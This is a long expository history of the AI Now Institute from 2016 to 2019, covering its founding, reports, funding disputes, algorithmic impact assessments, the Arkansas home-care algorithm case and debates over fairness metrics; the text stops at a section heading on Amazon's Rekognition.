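# The AI Now Institute at New York University, 2016 to 2019

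## From a White House symposium to a university institute

The AI Now Institute studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's jobs, medical care, legal rights and dealings with the police and welfare offices. It began as a symposium in New York in July 2016 and opened as an institute of New York University (NYU) in November 2017. By the end of 2019 it had published four annual reports, each with recommendations on how to build, use and regulate AI. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, worked at Microsoft and Google while they built it. Those jobs gave them a close view of the industry but also gave critics a reason to doubt the institute's independence.

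The founders were interested in systems already in use. Most of these rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large stores of past data and uses them to score, sort or predict. Judges were using such software to help decide on bail, and employers were using it to decide whom to hire. In a press release from the AI Now Institute (2017), Whittaker complained that nobody had agreed on a way to measure where the data came from or how the software would affect people.

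### The symposium of July 2016

Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research Group. An Obama administration initiative brought them together as co-chairs. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI to inform a government report later that year (announcement reposted by Silicon Valley Robotics, 2016). The Seattle workshop covered law and governance, the Washington one AI for social good, and the Pittsburgh one safety and control. The last, in New York on 7 July, covered the social and economic effects of AI over the next five to ten years, and its organisers named it AI Now.

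The White House and NYU's Information Law Institute hosted the New York event, with support from Google Open Research and Microsoft Research. So the two chairs' employers were backing AI Now more than a year before it became an institute. In May the plan had five themes: social inequality, labour, financial markets, healthcare and ethics. By July the plan no longer included financial markets.

According to the AI Now Institute, about 100 experts attended a day-long closed workshop, for which the organisers had circulated a primer on each theme, and then a free public programme that evening. At NYU's Skirball Center, the evening's panellists discussed consent to the use of personal data, what to do with footage from police body cameras, and AI's effect on income inequality. Crawford, as quoted in NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016),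 called these "the structural issues of the present" and asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they work and who would bear the risks. AI Now continued to ask these questions, which concern power more than engineering, in the years that followed.

### The launch at New York University

AI Now held its second symposium on 10 July 2017 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab. Some accounts put it in November, probably by confusing it with the launch at NYU. The November date cannot be right, because the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), published on 18 October, thanks the symposium's speakers.

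By then the federal government was no longer a partner. In their opening talk, Crawford and Whittaker said that the previous year's White House effort had "stalled" under President Trump (AI Now Institute, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*, 2017). The science office was no longer working on AI policy, and the Treasury Secretary had said that AI's effect on labour was not on his radar. The evening's panels covered bias, gaps in government policy, and rights and liberties. The founders ended their talk by announcing a new research institute in New York that would study four areas: bias and inclusion, labour and automation, critical infrastructure and safety, and basic rights and liberties. Its first partner was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and campaigns for civil rights.

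NYU celebrated the institute's official launch on 15 November 2017. *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, describes an institute with ties to six NYU schools, including law, business and engineering. Crawford and Whittaker joined Tandon's faculty and kept their posts at Microsoft and Google. The advisory board included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court; Sherrilyn Ifill, head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund; Nicole Wong, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration; and Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist.

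The institute grew quickly. Four people wrote the 2017 report, ten the 2018 report and sixteen the 2019 report. More than 1,000 people registered for the 2018 symposium. Foundations paid for at least part of the institute's work. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation supported the 2017 report, and the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 in October 2017 for a post to guide research on AI and civil rights. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of projects, lists $1.5 million from the philanthropic organisation Luminate in 2017. The entry appears twice, so there may have been one grant or two.

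NYU called the institute the first of its kind. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, made the claim narrower: AI Now was "the first university research center focused specifically on AI's social significance". (A second boast shrank in the same year. NYU had called AI Now the first AI research institute that women founded and led, and the 2018 report has it as "one of the few women-led AI institutes in the world".)

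The narrower claim is easier to defend against earlier work at Stanford, Harvard and MIT than against the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which produced *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), had been examining AI's influence on people, communities and society since the autumn of 2014. But it also covers the science and engineering of AI, and its main activity is to convene a panel every five years. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab anchored a fund for research applying the humanities and social sciences to AI. The fund had $27 million and was making grants from 2017, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), but both centres had wider remits than AI. The AI company DeepMind named the Leverhulme Centre alongside AI Now in 2017 as an academic group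 doing similar research. AI Now can claim priority over it only by reading "social significance" narrowly, as the present effects of systems in use.

Press coverage made a stronger claim than the institute did about the lack of earlier research. On the day of the launch, Gershgorn (2017) wrote in Quartz, in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger*, that there was almost no academic or corporate research on how AI affects society. Four months earlier, the founders had described "a big spike of research" on bias. Dwork, a member of the institute's advisory board, was the lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably began the mathematical study of fairness in algorithms.

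### Four annual reports

The institute made its recommendations mainly through its annual reports. The first grew out of the 2016 symposium and followed its four themes. The second surveyed a year of research, and the third took stock after a year of scandals at technology companies. The fourth, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), also discussed tenants, students and workers who had organised against particular uses of AI.

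| Report | Published | Recommendations | Main subject | Chief addressees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | After the July symposium | High-level recommendations | Inequality, labour, healthcare, ethics | People who make, use, govern and assess AI |
| 2017 | 18 October 2017 | 10 | Labour, bias, rights, ethics and governance | AI companies and researchers; public agencies in the first item |
| 2018 | December 2018 | 10 | Who answers for harm that AI systems do | Technology companies, then governments |
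| 2019 | 12 December 2019 | 12 | Movements against harmful AI, and inequality | Policymakers, advocates and researchers |

AI Now's best-known demand of 2017 was that agencies in fields such as criminal justice and welfare stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. In later reports, it also called for limits on facial recognition. Its demands of companies changed just as much over these years, most clearly in its view of ethics codes.

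### From ethics codes to workers' rights

An ethics code for AI is a list of principles, such as fairness or transparency, that a company or profession promises to follow. In 2017 Campolo and colleagues were fairly hopeful about such codes and saw "multiple signs of progress". Their tenth recommendation was that codes should be accompanied by strong oversight and that someone needed to connect their high-level principles to the daily work of developing, promoting and releasing products. But they noted that different codes might not fit together, and that most relied on the voluntary cooperation of individual researchers and engineers, although the interests that needed restraining were industrial, governmental and military. Their other recommendations to companies were mostly about good practice, such as testing systems for bias before release, monitoring them afterwards, and hiring people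 from outside computer science and giving them real power to decide.

More technology companies adopted ethics codes for AI during 2018. Microsoft published ethical principles in January, Facebook announced a commitment to ethical development in May and Google issued its "responsible practices" in June. In December, Whittaker and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely on these codes. First, studies had found that ethical commitments have little measurable effect on how people develop software unless an organisation ties them directly to its working practices and to some structure of accountability. Second, few codes came with any oversight, and companies rarely faced consequences for breaking their own.

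Both arguments leave codes a role. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that a code could help if a company built it into its development process and backed it with enforceable responsibility to the public. That is close to the 2017 position, but the two differ on who would enforce a code. The 2017 recommendation asked for "oversight and accountability mechanisms" without naming any, while the 2018 report named several, most of which would take some control away from management.

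AI Now recommended that technology companies give ordinary employees seats on the board of directors, set up external ethics advisory boards, and let independent experts audit important systems and publish their findings. It argued that internal governance was failing at most technology companies, so government regulation, though necessary, would not be enough by itself.

The demand about trade secrecy targeted firms that sell governments automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or supports decisions about people. If an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a score, that person may want to know how the software produced it, and the vendor can answer that the method is a trade secret. Neither the claimant nor an outside auditor can then find any error. Whittaker and colleagues asked vendors to waive trade secrecy claims, and asked agencies to insist on the waiver before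 signing a contract. Making the waiver a condition of the contract gives the proposal some force, since a vendor has little reason to give up a legal protection unless a sale depends on it.

The third group of demands was for technology workers to have the right to know what they are working on, to refuse a project on grounds of conscience, to organise, and to report wrongdoing in the public interest, all without retaliation. A year later Crawford and colleagues went further, demanding that tech workers be able "to contest unethical or harmful uses of their work", as quoted in AFP's *Researchers call for harnessing, regulation of AI*. Refusing a project protects one employee's conscience but may not change the project, while a right to contest its use would give employees a say in what the company does with it. According to The Next Web's summary, the 2019 list also called for workers of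 any kind, not only those in technology, to be able to contest exploitative or invasive AI with the help of unions.

### The protests at Google

The turn towards workers followed events in which Whittaker, one of the founders, took part. In March 2018 news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a drone surveillance programme of the US Department of Defense. Whittaker openly criticised the project. The news set off what Whittaker and colleagues called an "unprecedented wave" of organising across the industry. In June employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce asked their companies to end contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency. In November Whittaker helped organise a walkout at Google. Some 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment and, more broadly, over fairness and openness at work, as Kowitt (2019) reported in Fortune.

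The 2018 report came out the next month and recommended protection for employee organisers. There were grounds for thinking that employees could put pressure on a company where a code of ethics could not, because they had just done so. But the report was hardly neutral on the subject, since its first-listed author was an employee organiser at Google.

By the spring of 2019, Google had appointed an external council on AI ethics. Whittaker joined colleagues at Google in protesting the inclusion of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the council in April. The episode exposed a gap in AI Now's own proposals, which had included external ethics boards but had not specified who should choose their members.

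Later that month Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, another organiser of the walkout, wrote to their colleagues that Google was retaliating against them. In the letter, which HuffPost reprinted, Whittaker said that her role would change dramatically and that, to stay at the company, she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics and the AI Now Institute. She wrote that this had happened just after Google announced the end of the council. According to the ACLU, Stapleton said the company had demoted her and reversed the decision only after she hired a lawyer. The ACLU was AI Now's first partner, so it was not a neutral source.

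A Google spokeswoman told reporters, "There has been no retaliation here," according to The Hill's *Organizers of Google walkout say they’ve been targeted for retribution*. She said that the company prohibits retaliation and investigates all allegations, and that it often gives employees new assignments or reorganises teams as business needs change. In that statement, Google disputed the motive but did not deny that Whittaker's job was changing or that she had to choose between Google and AI Now. The timing supports Whittaker's account of the motive but doesn't prove it, since a company might also have ordinary reasons to object to an employee running an outside institute that criticises its industry.

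Whittaker left Google in mid-July 2019, as SiliconANGLE's *Google employee involved with walkout protest leaves the company* (2019) reported on the 16th. In her farewell note, which fellow organisers published as *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, she wrote that she had passed her thirteenth anniversary at the company that month. She said she was committed to AI Now and to organising for an accountable industry, and that Google "isn't a place where I can continue this work". The institute's symposium that year included a panel on organising among Amazon warehouse workers and gig-economy drivers, and worker organising was one of five themes in the founders' opening talk, AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019).

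### Company jobs and company money

Whittaker's departure ended one of the two company ties among the institute's leaders. In December 2019 an article in The Intercept raised the issue of its funding. The writer, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, had come to see the whole field as a lobbying effort. The writer argued that governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict and even ban its use. Technology companies, in this view, support the first two options and oppose the third, and they fund academic work on "ethical AI" to make their preference look scholarly. The article listed AI Now as an example, describing it as co-founded by a Microsoft researcher and partly funded by Microsoft, Google and DeepMind.

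The facts about funding are mostly sound. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, an unfriendly profile that takes its list of donors from the institute's own website, names among past funders Microsoft Research, DeepMind and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the fund the Media Lab had helped to run. The list omits Google, though Google's parent company owned DeepMind and Google's Open Research group had supported the 2016 symposium. Neither source gives the amounts the companies contributed or their share of the budget, so it is hard to judge how far the institute depended on them.

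The charge does not fit AI Now's recommendations well. By 2018 the institute was telling readers not to rely on voluntary codes. In 2019 it asked governments and businesses to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings and asked regulators to ban emotion-reading software from important decisions. By The Intercept's own account, the industry fights restrictions of this kind. Microsoft, Crawford's employer, was lobbying at the time for milder facial recognition laws that would require tests for bias, so its money seems to have had little influence on what the institute recommended.

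Money can also matter in subtler ways. A company can benefit from a critic's good name. AI Now was a member of the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had set up, and people at the Media Lab complained that non-profit members lent the Partnership respectability while having no power in it. The complaint was not about AI Now in particular, but it would apply. Depending on a company's money can also be a problem in itself, whatever the research concludes. *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019) quotes the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, for whom a university "abdicates its central role" when it takes a firm's money to study the moral and political side of that firm's core business. On this view, AI Now's tough recommendations are irrelevant, because nobody can see the studies that a grateful institute decides not to begin. Google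 replied in the same article that it pays for discrete pieces of research and that its grantees often publish work it disagrees with.

Whittaker's case suggests that a company may have more influence over a researcher by paying her salary than by giving her a grant. If her account is right, Google threatened her job to try to make her give up the institute, and she left Google instead.

The institute has since answered the criticism in general terms, stating on its website that it does not let past or present funders or host institutions dictate its areas of research or influence its findings, and that its output shows this. The output does support the claim about findings, but readers have to take the institute's word on the areas of research. The institute has also changed its practice. Since mid-2022 it has operated as an independent organisation and has taken no money from corporate donors,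 including the technology companies it studies.

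## Assessing the algorithms that governments use

In 2017, Campolo and colleagues made it AI Now's first recommendation that public agencies stop using "black box" systems. The recommendation covered criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, and applied to software licensed from a company, models trained by others, and programs written by an agency's own staff. It demanded, at a minimum, that the public could audit, test and review such systems and that the systems met accountability standards, so an agency could keep software that satisfied these conditions.

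The recommendation did not include a procedure for doing that. In April 2018 Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker proposed one, which they called an algorithmic impact assessment.

### How the assessment would work

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out a seven-step scheme. An agency would complete the first four steps before committing to a system.

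1. The agency publishes its own definition of an automated decision system. It does so even if it believes it has none, so that the public can judge whether the definition is reasonable.
2. It discloses every system it uses or plans to use, with the system's purpose, its reach, the rules for staff and the timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with any problems and why the system will do those communities more good than harm.
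4. It plans how outside researchers will examine the system once it is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments on all of this.
6. Anyone who thinks the agency has left out a system or assessed one badly can complain to an oversight body, or go to court if the agency will not put things right.
7. The agency repeats the exercise regularly, for example every two years, though a short update will do if little has changed.

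Assessing a system before signing a contract lets the agency settle its terms with the vendor and gives elected officials a chance to refuse. The rule would apply to gifts as well as purchases, because Palantir had given the New Orleans police its analytics platform for free, which made the platform less visible to the city council.

The main model was the environmental impact statement, which US federal agencies must write before major projects. Reisman and colleagues credited these statements with making agencies more sensitive to the environment, but they also described how officials in Corpus Christi, Texas, did not foresee that a planned highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, whose residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. The environmental law is also weaker than what AI Now wanted, since the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that it forbids uninformed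 decisions, not unwise ones. Reisman and colleagues wanted the public to be able to stop a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". A court would find it much harder to judge whether a system had failed in this way than whether an agency had filed the right documents.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies as well as public bodies to carry out a similar exercise, the data protection impact assessment. An organisation that finds a high risk must consult its data protection authority. But organisations do not have to publish their assessments, and the process does not include review by outside researchers or a way for individuals to challenge the result.

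Reisman and colleagues expected it to be hard to define which systems agencies must assess. A definition that is too broad would cover even spell-checkers, while one that is too narrow would leave out the software that assigns children to schools. The European definition of profiling would miss policing software that predicts crime by place instead of by person. They also expected vendors to claim trade secrecy, and wanted contracts to waive such claims at least for the results of testing and validation.

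They were less sure who would do the auditing. Outside researchers might have to do it unpaid, as "an unfunded tax", while in-house auditors might come to serve the agency's interests. They suggested a government-wide oversight body, like an inspector general's office, and money set aside for outside auditors. Finally, they worried that the assessment would become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". The right of challenge, the sixth step, was meant to prevent this, and much of the scheme's effectiveness therefore depends on it.

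### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, joined an Arkansas programme in 2008 that paid for a home carer. A nurse assessed her and allotted 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 an assessor came with a laptop, asked the usual questions and told her she would get 32 hours, a cut of 43%.

The new software used about 60 items from the assessment to sort each person into a "resource utilization group", and each group came with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer use their own judgement. The state had also lowered the maximum, so that most people could now get fewer than 40 hours, where the two earlier programmes had allowed up to 48 and 56, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). So some of the cuts resulted from policy and would have happened even if the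 software had no errors.

The vendor also made errors in accounting for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, as The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) recounts. The errors were discovered only because Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The cerebral palsy error may explain part of Dobbs's cut.

Whittaker and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Legal Aid won a ruling that the programme was "erroneous and unconstitutional". The courts ruled more narrowly. In the federal case, the state had tried to cut the care of Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, from 46 hours a week to 35. Her lawyers argued that the state was not using standards that people could find out, and that it had not properly explained the cut to her. In November 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016),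 rejected the first claim and upheld the second, so the state could not reduce her hours until it had sent her an adequate explanation. In a 2017 order on legal fees in the same case, the same judge called the claim she had lost "the core of the case". Her claims rested partly on the constitutional right to due process, but the violation the court found was the inadequate notice.

Seven other recipients sued in a state court. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the state's public notice of its new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change in method, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. He barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department then invited public comments, held five hearings and adopted a new rule, and Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette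 reported. The algorithm was therefore lawful again two months before AI Now published its report. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was nothing left to decide. "Erroneous" is a fair word for the software, but neither court based its ruling on the errors.

AI Now's assessment would have helped most with the failing that the judges found, because its second step would have required the department to describe the new method publicly before adopting it. The first step might have failed, because a definition limited to machine learning would have excluded the algorithm, a kind of scoring flowchart that fits on about 20 printed pages.

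The third step offered the best chance of preventing the harm. If the department had run the formula on people whose hours nurses had already set, it would have seen how large the cuts would be. The seven plaintiffs said their hours were cut by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A review of the design alone would probably have missed the vendor's mistakes, because they arose when the vendor put the formula into software. Finding them required a test of the program that assessors were using. Outside researchers might have done that under the fourth step, but only after the cuts had begun.

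Arkansas eventually carried out something like the fifth step. It took comments and held five hearings in 2018, then adopted the algorithm again, so consultation alone does not stop an agency from using a system it wants.

A formal right of challenge would have let recipients contest the assessment itself, but the department might have had nothing to replace the algorithm with. A federal official told the state in June 2018 that it could not go back to letting nurses decide, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, disputed this because federal rules did not require an algorithm and nurses had used their discretion until 2016. Stopping a bad system can also leave people without care. A backlog of almost 2,400 applications built up while the ban lasted.

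Renewal after two years would have come too late for anyone whose hours fell in 2016. The state switched to another method in January 2019, and De Liban told The Markup that the new assessment removed about 30% of previously eligible people.

### What lawsuits could do

In June 2018 AI Now held a workshop where lawyers and technical experts compared cases of this kind. AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), the workshop's report, describes early victories in cases about lack of notice and warns that such claims may get harder to bring as the systems become more accepted. A month later, Arkansas had corrected its notice and could use its algorithm again.

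Teachers in Houston sued their school district over its use of a company's secret software to judge them by their students' test scores. No one at the district could explain or reproduce the results. A federal judge let the teachers go to trial on the claim that this denied them due process, and the district settled and stopped using the software. In Idaho, the state had treated its formula for home-care funding as a trade secret. The local ACLU discovered in court that officials had built the formula on data so flawed that they discarded most of it.

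Lawsuits are an expensive way to find mistakes. In Jacobs's case, the court awarded Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs, a little over half of what it had requested, according to Davis in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Jacobs died a week after the judgment. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland still considered the courts useful in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 U.S. Report* (2019), because suits had reduced some of the harm and shown what flawed systems do to people. An assessment before adoption would put more of the cost on the agency, which also has the information needed for it.

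### New York City's task force

Reisman and colleagues used New York City's purchasing process as their example because the city was already considering how to hold its algorithms to account. The city's original bill, which was blunter than AI Now's scheme, would have made agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems, according to Greyerbiehl (2019), in *Automated Decision System Task Force*. The mayor's administration objected that this would breach contracts with vendors, so the council dropped the requirement and created a task force. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

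Mayor Bill de Blasio set up the task force in May 2018, and Whittaker was a member. Its volunteer members met for 18 months, according to PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019). By April 2019, some of them were accusing the city of withholding information. At a council hearing that month, officials said they had not yet settled on a definition of an automated decision system and could not name one system for the task force to study in detail, according to an article carried by TechYes.

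The city acted within the law. Local Law 49 did not require agencies to follow the task force's advice, as the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted at the front of its report, and it also protected proprietary information from disclosure. These provisions explain the city's conduct but do not fully excuse it, because the law had asked the group to recommend ways of overseeing systems, and the members could hardly do that well without seeing any.

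The task force reported in November 2019, recommending a central office in City Hall to guide agencies, a phased approach to new rules and more public education, according to StateScoop. It concluded that questions of fairness and accountability had no quick answers and that even the definition was difficult, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Whittaker, by then a former member, told WNYC in *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

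On 4 December, AI Now published its own account, *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" edited by Richardson (2019). A shadow report is usually a review of a government report by a coalition of non-governmental organisations, but this one was written in anticipation of the city's report and does not formally review it. According to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019), it describes the task force's dealings with the public as less satisfactory than the city's report does, and calls for more urgent changes in policy. One of AI Now's founders had sat on the task force, so the shadow report was partly a participant's account.

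The city replied that a new algorithms officer would continue the work and make agencies' use of algorithms "fair, equitable, and transparent". Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, called the post an effort "to seem like they did something", quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Members of the task force praised it as a first step, though some of them worked for the city. Since 2022, another city law has required agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use, which is close to the second step of AI Now's scheme.

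The argument over definitions also applies to AI Now's proposal. Reisman and colleagues would have let each agency write its own definition, so that work could begin without citywide agreement. But an agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have written a narrow definition, and residents would have had to use the sixth step to make it reconsider.

### Canada and the US federal government

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and uses the same name, algorithmic impact assessment, for a questionnaire. Officials answer about a hundred scored questions on a system's risks and what they have done to reduce them. If the score for precautions reaches 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score places the system in one of four levels, which determines how much peer review, explanation and human involvement it needs. At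 the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

The White House budget office issued a memorandum in April 2025 that replaced a Biden-era one. It gave federal agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

| Element | AI Now, 2018 | Canada's directive | US federal memorandum, 2025 |
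|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before acquisition | Before the system goes into use | Before deployment |
| Who assesses | The agency, then outside researchers | The department, with peer review above the lowest level | The agency, with a reviewer not involved in development |
| What the public sees | Definition, list of systems and assessment | The completed assessment | A yearly list of uses, but not the assessments |
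| Public comment | A formal comment period | No comment period; the questionnaire asks about consultation | Feedback from users and the public, where appropriate |
| Challenge | To the assessment and to the system's use | To the individual decision | To the individual decision, where appropriate |
| Renewal | Regularly, for example every two years | On a schedule, and when the system changes | Periodically |
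| If the agency falls short | Oversight body or court | The government's internal compliance measures | The agency must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |

Both governments adopted the self-assessment but did not give the public a right to contest it. Governments had long used impact assessments for privacy and the environment, so the resemblance does not show that AI Now influenced either government.

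Neither set of rules would have protected Dobbs, because both bind only national governments and Arkansas is a state. Canada's definition would cover software like the Arkansas algorithm, because it includes systems that follow fixed rules. The US memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a federal agency using a similar algorithm might not have to assess it.

### Objections to impact assessments

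Critics of impact assessments agree that agencies should think before they buy a system, but doubt that an assessment will make them do so honestly. Andrew Selbst, a law professor who had helped to edit AI Now's 2017 report, made this argument most fully in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argued that any scheme needs the cooperation of the people who build a system, because only they know enough to assess it, but that they have reasons to avoid liability and keep the project going. Selbst was writing mainly about companies, but an agency under pressure to cut costs is in much the same position. Arkansas officials, for example, would have been assessing a tool they had already promised the federal government they would use.

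Selbst still supported assessments, partly because they leave a record of what people knew and tested, which lawmakers can use later. Reisman and colleagues offered a more direct remedy, which was to use outside researchers whom affected communities could help choose and whose findings would be public. Its effectiveness depends on funding, and they suggested several ways to pay for it without choosing one.

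Another objection, made by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), is that assessors choose what to count as an impact, and what they count may be a poor measure of the harm people suffer. In Arkansas, for example, Brant Fries, whose research group designed the tool, reported to the state that the diabetes omission had hurt about 19% of recipients, but he did not regard it as an error. An assessment that counted departures from an approved formula and one that counted lost hours of care could have reached opposite conclusions about the same software. Reisman and colleagues wanted agencies to name the harms in advance and consult the people affected. That would reveal the disagreement earlier, but somebody would still have to resolve it.

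Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. In another 2021 report, *Assembling Accountability*, the same group of researchers argued that an assessment holds nobody to account unless an outside body can judge it and impose consequences. Reisman and colleagues had provided for such a body, but only a legislature, not an agency, can give the public a right to sue. New York's council had settled for a task force whose advice the city could ignore.

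## Bias and emotion-reading software

In 2017 most computer scientists who studied bias measured harm by lost jobs, refused loans and denied bail. That year Crawford, Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a wider definition of harm in *The Problem With Bias*, a paper for a conference on the history of computing. In December Crawford presented the idea in a keynote to about 8,000 people at machine learning's largest conference, then called NIPS.

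### Two kinds of harm

Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from a group. In the keynote, Crawford gave the example of a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women, according to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*. Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces a demeaning view of a group, whether or not it withholds anything. Google Photos did this when it labelled photographs of black people "gorillas". Nobody was denied a loan because of the label, so checking only how the system distributed resources and opportunities would not have revealed the harm.

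Representational harm can lead to allocative harm. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that searching Google for a "black-sounding" name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements link black people with crime in viewers' minds, and an employer who sees them when looking up an applicant may decide not to hire. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford argued that representational harm lies at the root of all allocative harm. That seems too strong, since a coding error can cause allocative harm without a demeaning stereotype, as when the vendor's errors in Arkansas reduced people's hours of home care. Whittaker and colleagues made a more defensible claim in 2018, that harmful representations often lead to allocative harm.

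Other research soon took up the distinction, including *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019). Representational harm is difficult to correct. Google's image search for "CEO" used to return almost only men, and Google eventually rebalanced the results. Crawford asked in her keynote who gets to make such corrections and whose idea of neutrality they follow. Matching the results to the present share of women among chief executives repeats the past exclusion of women, but showing women in half of them depicts a parity that does not yet exist.

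*Fairness in representation* (2019) proposed two mathematical definitions of stereotyping and described how stereotypes lead to allocative harm later on. Its remedies worked on synthetic data, but that does not show they could recognise an insult like the one in Google Photos.

### Why formulas for fairness were not enough

AI Now doubted technical remedies for bias from the start. In 2017 Campolo and colleagues warned against looking for a one-time "fix" for fairness, because bias in a field such as policing or medicine has a history that engineers may not know. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues examined the formulas used to define fairness.

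The simplest rule forbids a system from using race, gender or anything closely correlated with them, such as a ZIP code. But women reoffend less often than men in many places, so software that ignores gender overstates their risk and may lead judges to treat them too harshly. Another rule, classification parity, requires a system to make errors equally often in each group. A third, calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing in each group, so if 60% of white defendants with a high score reoffend, 60% of black defendants with a high score should too.

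A system can satisfy either parity or calibration and badly fail the other, though the two sound similar. In a hypothetical example, software rates 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 60% of those rated "high" reoffend, as do 20% of those rated "low".

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 80 | 20 |
| – reoffend | 48 | 12 |
| – do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Low rating | 20 | 80 |
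| – reoffend | 4 | 16 |
| – do not reoffend | 16 | 64 |
| High ratings among those who do not reoffend | 32 of 48 (67%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, yet two-thirds of the people in group A who will not reoffend get a high rating, compared with one-ninth in group B. A judge who detained everyone with a high rating would needlessly lock up 32 people from group A and 8 from group B. The software's mistaken low ratings also favour group B, going to 16 of its 28 reoffenders but only 4 of the 52 in group A.

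When one group reoffends at a higher rate than another, a calibrated risk score has to put a larger share of that group in the high-risk category, even if the software has no bugs. That share includes many people who would not have reoffended. Mathematicians have proved that no score can be calibrated and also produce false positives and false negatives equally often in each group, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Whittaker and colleagues concluded that each formula contains an assumption about what is fair. Someone has to decide which errors matter most, because that choice can't be derived mathematically.

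The data may also be wrong. Records of reoffending are largely records of arrest, and Crawford pointed out in a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast that police in the United States have long been more likely to stop and arrest people of colour and the poor. If the police caught people in group A for things that people in group B got away with, the 52 and the 28 partly measure policing, and so will a score calibrated to them.

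AI Now also had an objection that would apply even if the data were perfect. Whittaker and colleagues summarised it with a borrowed phrase, "parity is not justice". Engineers might make facial recognition equally accurate for dark and light skin, but if the police then used it mainly in poor and non-white neighbourhoods, the people there would still bear most of the surveillance. Similarly, an accurate forecast of where crime will happen does not make policing fairer if officers use it to harass residents. Green and Hu made a similar case in *The Myth in the Methodology*, arguing that statistical measures are ill-suited to political and ethical questions. A fairness formula assumes that the system will be used, and AI Now wanted the public to be able to dispute whether it should be.

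In 2018 IBM, Google and Microsoft released tools for measuring or reducing bias, Facebook announced one for its own engineers, and the consulting firm Accenture said its software could help clients "essentially eliminate the bias in algorithms". Whittaker and colleagues also feared that a company would run such a tool, declare the problem solved and skip more expensive changes.

They wanted to keep the metrics, accepting that a metric can show whether a system meets a particular idea of fairness and can inform an argument about what the system is for. The case for keeping metrics is probably stronger than they made it. Without counting errors by group, nobody would know that group A's harmless members were faring so badly, and the best-known evidence against police use of facial recognition came from the same kind of count.

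### The test of Amazon's Rekognition

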